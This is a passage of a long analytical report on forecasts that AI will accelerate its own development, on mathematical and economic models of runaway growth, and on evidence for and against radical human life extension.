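The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published the assessment. In August its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that all the forecasters involved now think one will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by the end of that year.

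METR's finding was the largest reason. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. The group uses 1.7, a speed-up that was considered very unlikely even in Kokotajlo's forecast. Other specialists were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

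Because the result had shown that something was wrong with their main model, the forecasters also tried simpler methods that extend a recent trend:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 | Some settings come from the model that had just failed |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
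| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The data come from Anthropic and cover a short period |
| The extra research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| A simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 | It assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion |

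Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If either source is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. The forecasters also point out that most of the simple methods ignore the further speed-up that automation itself would bring, so the true dates could be earlier.

Forecasts based on Anthropic's automation figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through only two points, 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, speeding up and then levelling off, passes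 95 per cent in about March 2027. Nordmann found the same problem in the forecast about brain-computer interfaces.

The forecasts also depend on which of METR's numbers is right. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected and would justify a much smaller revision. METR's main estimate is nearer to 2, and the group was right to take it seriously. But moving the expected date by more than a year because of one uncertain measurement requires a lot of confidence in it.

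### Sooner is not the same as explosive

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, distinguishes two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's assessment. He finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the evidence implies for each, assuming that the supply of computing power does not speed up.

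In the first stage, more capable AI does more research work. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because useful research work seems to have risen very fast while the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. His conclusion depends on disputed estimates of how much AI helps. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the effect is very strong, but if the 1.3 figure from OpenAI's survey is closer, Davidson has little reason to change his mind.

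In the second stage, more research work adds to the total research effort, but it might add very little if researchers, human or artificial, had to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The most extreme version of this view holds that extra work barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Progress at Anthropic sped up although growth in training compute did not, which is evidence against that version. Davidson wrote in his first draft that the evidence ruled out such strong views, but six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme one. The later wording is better because nobody outside the company knows how much its compute for experiments grew.

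A more moderate view is that shortages of computing power will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Davidson finds this more plausible, but a doubling of the pace is too small to test it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives mild support to people who expect an explosion, but METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

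In the third stage, more research effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because some recent progress seems to have come more easily than before. He also argues that sceptics who accept that progress doubled, but doubt that AI added much research work, need another explanation. Either each unit of effort now produces more progress, which strengthens the third stage, or other inputs such as staff and computing power grew faster. Tadepalli attributes the acceleration to computing power for experiments, which is a consistent position. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the figures.

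Davidson, who is less convinced than the AI Futures Project, concludes that the evidence for accelerating progress is real but not overwhelming, and that it "could still go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, which would itself be hard for governments and companies to handle.

Tadepalli adds that an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to become superhuman at law, management or biology, where less work can be checked automatically and each lesson may take months to learn. METR measured progress towards AI that is superhuman at AI research, so its results should not change the mind of anyone who doubts that such an AI would become superhuman in other fields.

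### The next thing to watch

AI already helps to build better AI, and the effect is large enough for outsiders to measure, so recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has begun. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a more demanding threshold. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thought METR's findings already met this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

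Several of the milestones above remain unmet. METR found that AI cannot yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". No company has shown that it has an automated coder, let alone a superhuman AI researcher. No intelligence explosion is under way either. AI research would have to run at six times its old pace to fit three years of progress into six months, but METR's central estimate is about twice.

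The next milestone will probably be a time horizon of 40 hours, which one researcher at a frontier company said in 2025 would be a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. At the current rate, public models will reach it in about January 2027. But that would be only weak evidence that an explosion is close, because almost everyone now expects models to reach 40 hours, including people who doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research.

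METR's evaluation-design task is a better test because METR's staff work outside the companies that build the models, the result is public, and the task requires judgement that benchmarks mostly don't measure. So far no model has designed an evaluation that the staff consider useful. If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, models should start regularly producing useful evaluations well before the end of that year. If they still can't by December 2027, the AI Futures Project's current forecast will almost certainly have failed, however long the models' time horizons have become.

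A second assessment inside Anthropic would be even more informative. If research were still moving at about double its old pace, that would suggest AI had given it a large boost without each improvement making the next one come faster. Three or four times the old pace, with no matching rise in computing power for experiments, would be the best evidence so far that this feedback is happening.

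## Whether growth can run away, in theory and in the economy

Many mathematical models of self-improving AI build on one equation. If *A* is an AI system's ability, it grows at the rate

*dA/dt* = *k* × *A*ʳ

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* measures how strongly an AI's present ability helps to raise it further.

- If *r* is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential.
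- If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve goes vertical at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

If *r* is 1.5, *k* is 1 per year and *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = 4/(2 − *t*)², where *t* is the time in years. The first doubling takes about 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, because each takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. These times add up to exactly 2 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. *A* is only 4 after one year, but 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99. If *r* were 1 instead, *A* would reach just 7.4 after two years.

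For AI research, *r* depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which raises *r*, while good ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. Growth runs away only if the first effect is stronger. Li and colleagues take their figures from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, whose central estimates put *r* at about 1.39 once AI does all the research. These estimates are very uncertain, and one estimate of the ratio between the two effects has a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Using a spread of values that matches this interval, Li and colleagues get a 74 per cent chance that growth runs away. If it does, and software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, the median wait for the vertical point is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

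### A good fit to the past

The curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population is roughly the case in which *r* is 2. The yearly growth rate is then 1 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. With about 67 years to go in 1960, the curve has population doubling by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018, an eightfold rise. The real population grew less than threefold, from three billion in 1960 to eight billion in 2022.

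Population growth peaked at about 2.2 per cent a year in 1964, above the 1.6 per cent the forecast required, shortly before the forecast began to fail.

The curve had fitted well because of a real feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Then people in richer societies chose to have fewer children, so more food no longer led to more people. Economists who model AI have revived this kind of growth because a company with a better AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it without waiting for the population to grow. But the new loop also depends on chips, electricity and experiments, and a curve fitted to past progress can't show whether these will keep up.

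### Why a vertical rise needs ever shorter rounds

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose ability grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*, perhaps because each AI researcher gets a little more productive as the number of colleagues rises. An ability of 10 then grows to 100, 10,000 and 100 million at equal intervals. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. In 2003 Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than growth that reaches infinity, because he could not see how anyone would get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

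The usual equation has no such middle case, and even among more general equations it is a narrow exception. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model allows for the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI helps design its successor, and a company must train the successor before it can start on the next one. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even a single second, then only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is finite, however large the gains are.

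Ability therefore rises vertically only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Ability then grows without limit within that year, even if each round adds only one point.

Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of *A*, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't shrink quite fast enough. In the second, each round adds only 1/*n* to ability, but this produces a singularity because the rounds shrink very slightly faster, taking 1/*n*^1.01 years.

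But the first process would change the world much sooner. Starting from 1, its ability reaches a 620-digit number after about two years. The second process has gained only about 14 points after a million rounds, which take thirteen and a half years, and it needs about a century to go vertical. So whether a curve goes vertical is a poor guide to whether people could keep up with it.

The theorem also implies that a rising growth rate need not lead to a singularity. Ord points out that an AI's ability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on for ever without producing one, though many people would conclude from this pattern that a singularity was coming. Ability would still rise about 310-fold in the first year.

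### Factories, training runs and experiments

Some rounds of improvement take much longer than others. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software around it, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains probably run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but Ord thinks each has some minimum, because factories take time to build and some experiments take time to produce results. Medicine has the same problem with clinical trials that last for years.

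If rounds can get shorter only up to a point, and each multiplies ability by about the same factor, Ord expects growth in stages. It starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. Even with the limit on round length, growth could be extremely fast. If each round doubles ability and AI cuts the length of a round from six months to one month, ability would grow by a factor of 4,096 a year instead of 4.

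Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. They prove that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity in their model. With a three-month delay and the working paper's central estimates, the number of digits in *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Growth could therefore remain finite but still be too fast for people to manage.

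A graph can also go vertical because of the metric it plots. An AI that fails one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure, and one that fails one in a thousand averages a thousand. If it stops failing, the number becomes infinite, though its reliability has only risen from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord warns that time horizons behave in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be bad at learning from experience or inventing anything new.

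Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training runs. This is sensible because the length of a training run is easy to measure, while there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. If the time between generations fell from six months to six weeks and kept falling, that would be much better evidence of runaway growth than another benchmark record.

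### How soon an observer could tell

Past data cannot settle whether growth will go vertical, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability no AI has reached. Li and colleagues address the more practical question of how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth.

The setup favours the observer, who sees each new idea as it arrives, knows the original rate of ideas, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer decides only once and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The answer depends mostly on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

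| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Rise in ability by then | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 8 days |

An observer has many chances to notice that the gaps between ideas are shrinking if the ideas are small and numerous, but gets hardly any warning if they are few and large. When each idea speeds up the next by less, the observer needs more ideas to notice the shrinking gaps, but the number rises less than proportionally. If the effect is an eighth as strong, the observer needs about four times as many.

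Real observers are in a much worse position. They don't know the original rate precisely, so by the paper's unproved estimate they would need about 1.6 times as many ideas to detect an acceleration. They also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, and no test of fixed length can reliably detect one that may be arbitrarily slight. Outsiders mostly see finished models, each of which combines hundreds of small improvements, so they are closer to the bottom of the table than the company's own researchers. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace doesn't settle whether progress keeps accelerating, because a single step up to a faster steady rate would look much the same.

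In the same model, a company that responded to a warning by permanently moving half its AI researchers from capabilities to safety would delay the singularity by a factor of about 2.6 but not prevent it. To get ordinary exponential growth instead, the company would have to keep raising the share of researchers working on safety, to 47 per cent when its AI was ten times as capable as today's and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times as capable. Even that would not ensure that safety research kept up.

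### Nordhaus's tests

Runaway progress in software need not produce runaway economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly, and his paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) proposes tests for whether one is coming. A 2017 draft of the paper explains the main difficulty with a joke about people who love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". Making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

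In Nordhaus's model, whether growth accelerates depends mostly on how easily businesses can replace labour with information capital (computers, software and similar equipment) as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on information capital, which helps to produce more information capital, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, labour limits growth, and better computers eventually stop adding to it.

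In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity at 1.25 and lets information capital improve by 10 per cent a year. Growth stays modest for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages grow by 200 per cent a year in year 80 because, although workers receive a small share of total income, that income is enormous.

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products whose prices were falling fastest because of technology. American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929 showed them shifting slightly away from those products, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The six main tests concern production. The table compares Nordhaus's results from the draft, which used data up to about 2015, with a July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

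| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between labour and capital above 1? | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to estimate consistently |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No | Dropped, because the ratio might fall in a singularity |
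| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly | One measure strong, two mild |
| Is there rapid productivity growth that official figures miss? | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. He took it to be the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year, and by projecting the two positive trends forward he put it about a century away or more. These dates are the weakest part of the paper, because he assumed that capital's share would keep rising at its recent pace, when the question is whether that pace will increase. A straight line drawn through the early years of his own simulation would also fail to predict the later years.

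The tests are more useful than the dates. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* discusses an earlier version of the paper, which had a somewhat different list of tests, and four of its six predictions had the wrong sign. One of them was faster wage growth, according to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*. A participant there thought the results were real evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that Nordhaus relied on fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technology. Both points are fair. Data that end in 2015 can rule out a singularity that was already visible then, but they are weak evidence about the effects of AI systems that nobody had yet built.

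### What the figures show in 2026

The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. Output growth and productivity growth, the results that matter most, are among the neutral ones.

The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before today's AI. The lab compares recent figures with a range centred on the 2010 level, so the continuation of an old trend can count as evidence. The lab chose this comparison deliberately, because a lasting shift towards capital is part of what the theory predicts, but a "strong" result therefore need not mean that anything changed when AI improved.

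Real interest rates depend partly on what people expect. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Rates are high enough to be mild evidence that investors expect a singularity, but they are far from proof, because government borrowing can also raise them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic than the results of its tracker suggest. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He thinks businesses are moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which years of spending on AI begin to pay off. The estimate came as official statisticians cut their count of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace.

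One good year is weak evidence of a lasting change, and a jump in output per worker need not come from AI. Even if growth of 2.7 per cent lasted, output per hour would take 26 years to double, compared with less than four at Nordhaus's 20 per cent. American growth has also jumped before without starting a new era. The Foundation for American Innovation says growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in 2004 and 2021, and attributes the first jump to a housing boom and the second to the recovery from the pandemic. It also quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, in which he acknowledges a "productivity puzzle".

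Investment is growing much faster than productivity. Five technology companies spent about $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022 and roughly $380 billion in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an economic paper that estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States. In the paper's model, the boom needed to justify this spending would raise average growth from 2 to 7 per cent. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, though still far below Nordhaus's threshold. The companies would have to expect such a boom for their investment to be rational, but they could be wrong, or they could be spending mainly because they fear falling behind one another.

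### Whether the hardest tasks hold back the rest

AI has increased some kinds of output far more than the finished products they contribute to. At Anthropic, for example, code output has grown far more than the pace of model improvement. Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. As Li and colleagues recount, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Computers can check many of these proofs, so checking may not slow progress for long, but people still have to understand the results before they can build on them.

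How much such bottlenecks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important kinds of task. AI multiplies output of the first kind by 1,000, while people do the second kind just as before. In economists' standard formula, if the elasticity is 0.5, total output only doubles, and further improvements in the AI add almost nothing. At an elasticity of 1, total output rises about 32 times, and at 1.25, about 96 times. Nordhaus found an elasticity close to 1 but could not tell whether the true value is above or below 1, so his data are compatible with very different outcomes.

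If everyone whose work AI took over switched to the second kind of task, total output in the pessimistic case would rise about fourfold instead of twofold. That would still be a single large gain rather than accelerating growth.

Optimists reply that no task has to stay in the second group. In Nordhaus's example, going from two airline pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over old tasks while people invent new ones. Nordhaus thinks truly superintelligent machines would win that race because they would also take over the work of automating tasks. He doesn't think energy is a decisive obstacle either, since computers now use roughly one ten-trillionth as much energy per calculation as in the 1940s. That argument is much stronger for information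 than for food, houses or steel.

A bottleneck is therefore a strong reason to expect slower growth only while some essential task still needs people. To track whether people are still needed, the Stanford lab traces each dollar that customers spend on electronics back through the whole supply chain and measures how much goes to workers and how much to the owners of machines, software and other capital. If all of it went to capital, machines would be making machines without human labour. In July 2026 capital's share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below the peak it had reached earlier this century.

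## Living much longer

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. This rate is enough to calculate how fast medicine would have to improve to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy each year.

A risk of death that doubles every eight years rises by about 9 per cent a year. To cancel that rise, medicine has to cut the death rate at every age by about 8.3 per cent a year (1.09 × 0.917 ≈ 1). Next year's 71-year-olds would then face the same risk as this year's 70-year-olds, and so on at every age, so people would grow older without their remaining life expectancy falling. With slower progress, a person's risk would still double, but over more than eight years.

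| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | What happens to an ageing person's risk |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 8 years |
| 1 per cent | Doubles every 9 years |
| 2 per cent | Doubles every 10.4 years |
| 5 per cent | Doubles every 20 years |
| 8.3 per cent | Stays the same |
| 10 per cent | Halves every 37 years |

Death rates among older people in rich countries have fallen by roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year since the middle of the twentieth century. Escape velocity requires death rates to fall at least four times as fast, at every age, for as long as people want to keep living.

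The figures in Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer* show progress slowing, although it calls the goal increasingly attainable as progress accelerates. American life expectancy at birth rose by 0.17 years per year between 1950 and 2000 (from 68.1 to 76.8) and by 0.11 years per year between 2000 and 2019 (from 76.8 to 78.9). By the eight-year rule, the slower rate corresponds to death rates falling by about 1 per cent a year.

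The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey did much to popularise the idea. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, used a rounder figure of 10 per cent a year and concluded that, if medicine reached and sustained that rate, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150. People who were already frail when the first treatments arrived would spend years at high risk and mostly die, while people slightly younger would never become frail.

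A person whose yearly risk of death stopped rising with age would still be far from immortal. An American aged 50 has about a 0.4 per cent chance of dying within a year. Someone who kept that risk for ever would live another 250 years on average, but would have only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. In a reply published in Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005), de Grey agreed that anyone hoping to reach 1,000 must get well below a 50-year-old's risk. An 80-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 5 per cent, would live another 20 years on average if that risk stayed constant, instead of about nine.

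De Grey's route to escape velocity starts with treatments that add 30 per cent to healthy life, or about 20 years. The first people treated could then live long enough to receive a second generation of treatments, and so on. But by the eight-year rule, adding 20 years would require cutting death rates to less than a fifth of their present level, which no treatment has come close to doing. The second generation would then have to cut them by the same proportion again within 20 years.

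In 2004 de Grey thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. In 2021 he gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. Kurzweil's latest date for it is also about 2036, which is at the end of the near term.

### A record from 1997

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, died in 1997 at 122. Nobody has reached 120 since, although far more people now live past 100.

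The public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the best-known case against radical life extension in a 2024 paper. They studied some of the world's longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Peter Attia MD describes the result as people crowding closer to a limit that has not moved. Olshansky and colleagues expect at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung. In 2009, other demographers had thought that most babies born in rich countries since 2000 would reach that age if progress continued.

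Olshansky's explanation, in TIME, is that clean water, vaccines and better drugs are close to the limit of what they can do. Arithmetic supports this, because a child saved from diphtheria may gain 70 years, but halving adult death rates at every age and from every cause would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Adding another eight would require halving those rates again.

In 2025 the demographers José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar conclusion by following people born in the same year instead of combining the death rates of a single year. In 23 rich countries, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains of about two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, and they expect none of these groups to live to 100 on average.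 More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller declines in deaths before the age of five, because few such deaths are left to prevent.

Calment's record is weaker evidence than the averages. A 110-year-old has about a 50 per cent chance of dying within the year. If that risk stays the same at older ages, only about one 110-year-old in 4,000 will reach 122, so the record could stand for decades even if the oldest people were becoming somewhat healthier. The unbroken record does show that nothing doctors now do for people over 110 helps very much.

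Advocates of treating ageing reply that all these figures describe medicine aimed at particular diseases. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that an industry working on the causes of ageing should do much better than one that treated only its symptoms. The reply is reasonable, since a trend in one kind of medicine can't rule out success in another. But medicine aimed at the causes of ageing has no record in people, good or bad.

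Olshansky partly agrees with them. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* says the 2024 paper found radical life extension all but impossible this century, but the paper makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing itself. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in Flood, *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, and wants more funding for ageing research. He disagrees with them about whether such treatments are close.

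### A thousand middle-aged mice

De Grey thinks that ageing is an accumulation of several kinds of damage, and that doctors should repair it instead of trying to slow the metabolism that causes it. Repairing only one kind would achieve little, because the others would kill the patient at about the same age. He therefore predicts that treatments will do far more in combination than alone. Researchers can test this in mice within a few years.

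In 2004 Aubrey de Grey proposed a milestone called "robust mouse rejuvenation", in which researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. He thought this was likely within ten years if the field received about $100 million a year, but it did not receive that much.

The milestone has since become easier. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, from LEV Foundation, the charity where de Grey leads research, sets a target of adding 12 months to both the average and maximum lifespan of mice that normally live at least 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months. That would double their remaining life. Under the original definition, the same mice would have started treatment at 20 months and gained 20. The new target is still far beyond anything researchers have achieved in middle-aged mice.

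The foundation's first trial used 1,000 mice, starting at about 19 months of age, and gave different groups different combinations of four treatments:

- rapamycin, a drug that changes how cells respond to nutrients;
- a drug meant to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die;
- a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes;
- blood stem cells from young donors.

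The last mouse in the trial died in February 2025. Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but the oldest survivors did not live dramatically longer. Males given all four treatments survived better than males given only rapamycin for most of the trial. Among females, rapamycin alone worked almost as well as all four together. Females given everything except rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for a year, then died so quickly that their survival dropped to the level of the untreated mice. The foundation concludes that the benefit of one round of repair wears off.

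De Grey called the trial a "qualified win", but conceded in LEV Foundation (2025) that it had extended the mice's lives only about as much as researchers had managed for decades by restricting calories. This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because he had argued in 2004 that eating less would add little more time to the lives of long-lived species than to those of short-lived ones, perhaps months for a person as for a mouse. If the mice benefited through the same mechanism as calorie restriction, a similar treatment would do almost nothing for people. De Grey would answer that repair works differently, but this trial can't show that it does.

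The trial was also a poor test of one of its four treatments. The drug targeting senescent cells probably broke down in the gut, since the mice showed none of its usual side effects on the blood.

A second trial should be much more informative. The LEV Foundation plans to give 2,000 mice eight treatments, including partial cell reprogramming, and to repeat the doses, at an estimated cost of $5 million. In December 2025, it expected the main phase to start around the middle of 2026 and produce significant results in 2028 (*Progress at LEVF*, 2025). Yabluchanskiy (2026) predicts that better dosing will make little difference to maximum lifespan, because the limit is biological. De Grey expects the opposite. The two sides in this debate rarely make predictions that the same experiment can test so soon.

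Simpler methods already lengthen the lives of mice. NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* reports that the weight-loss drug semaglutide does so even when treatment starts late in life. Many millions of people already take drugs of this kind, so researchers will learn how they affect human death rates much sooner than they will for any new treatment.

### Three patients and an injection in the eye

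Partial cell reprogramming is the most ambitious treatment to have been tried in people. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can return a mature cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers switch on some of these genes briefly, hoping to make old cells work like young ones without losing their identity as, for example, eye or liver cells. In 2020 a team led by David Sinclair at Harvard used three of the genes to restore sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

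The American company Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that it had treated the first patient in a trial of the same approach. A virus carries the three genes into the eye, where they are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) describes the company's October report on its first three glaucoma patients.

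After 56 days, none of the three had suffered a serious side effect. Two could detect light more than 4 decibels fainter than before in at least 28 per cent of the points tested across their field of view. An independent safety board recommended tripling the dose. Griffin (2026), in *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, points out that the trial has no control group and that people often do better on this test because they have taken it before. The company plans to treat up to 18 people and, according to Veeva, a trial directory, will follow them for up to five years.

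The trial mainly tested safety, since reprogramming a cell too far could cause cancer. The result is encouraging on that question but provides very little evidence about lifespan. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, told 中国科学报 (*全球首例！细胞“年轻化”疗法启动人体试验用重编程治疗青光眼*, 2026) that the eye was a sensible place to start because mistakes there are unlikely to kill anyone. For the same reason, the eye is a poor guide to the rest of the body. Even if the patients' sight keeps improving, researchers will still have to find out whether the patients' cells became younger or merely healthier. The company calls rejuvenating the whole body a distant goal.

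### Dogs, pills and clocks

Dogs share people's homes and many of their diseases. Large breeds live only about ten years, so a trial of survival in dogs can finish fairly quickly. In one such trial, the Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs, researchers planned to give 580 middle-aged dogs either rapamycin or a placebo for a year and then follow them for two more. They chose that number to let the trial detect a 9 per cent increase in lifespan.

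The American company Loyal is testing a daily life-extension pill in about 1,300 older dogs. In February 2025 US regulators accepted that the pill had a reasonable expectation of being effective, one of the steps towards a conditional licence. That licence would let Loyal sell the pill before the trial ends. It would be a regulatory milestone, because officials would have approved a drug to extend life rather than to treat a disease, but it would not show that the pill works.

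No country has approved a drug for human ageing. Nir Barzilai, an American physician, designed a trial to show regulators how a company might earn such an approval. In the trial, called TAME, 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 would take either metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo for about six years. The researchers would measure how long each person went without dying or developing one of several diseases of old age, including cancer, heart disease and dementia. If one drug delayed them all, it would probably be slowing something they have in common. Barzilai began discussing the design with regulators in 2015, but ten years later he still hadn't raised the money. Metformin is out of patent, so no company stands to profit. Its effects are also modest and its record in mice is poor, so a failed trial would be weak evidence against stronger drugs.

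Researchers can get answers faster by treating one disease. A trial published in October 2026, which Griffin describes, tested two drugs that kill senescent cells in 31 people with scarred, fatty livers. Scarring improved in 47 per cent of those who took the drugs (about eight people) and 7 per cent of those who took a placebo (about one). This is good early evidence that removing senescent cells can help a damaged human liver, but the trial did not test whether removing them makes anyone live longer.

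A reliable measure of a person's biological age would solve much of this problem, and many companies sell tests meant to provide one. Researchers build these "clocks" by training a statistical model to predict people's age or risk of death from chemical marks on their DNA or proteins in their blood. But a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause, so changing it may not extend life. Grey hair, for example, predicts age quite well, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer.

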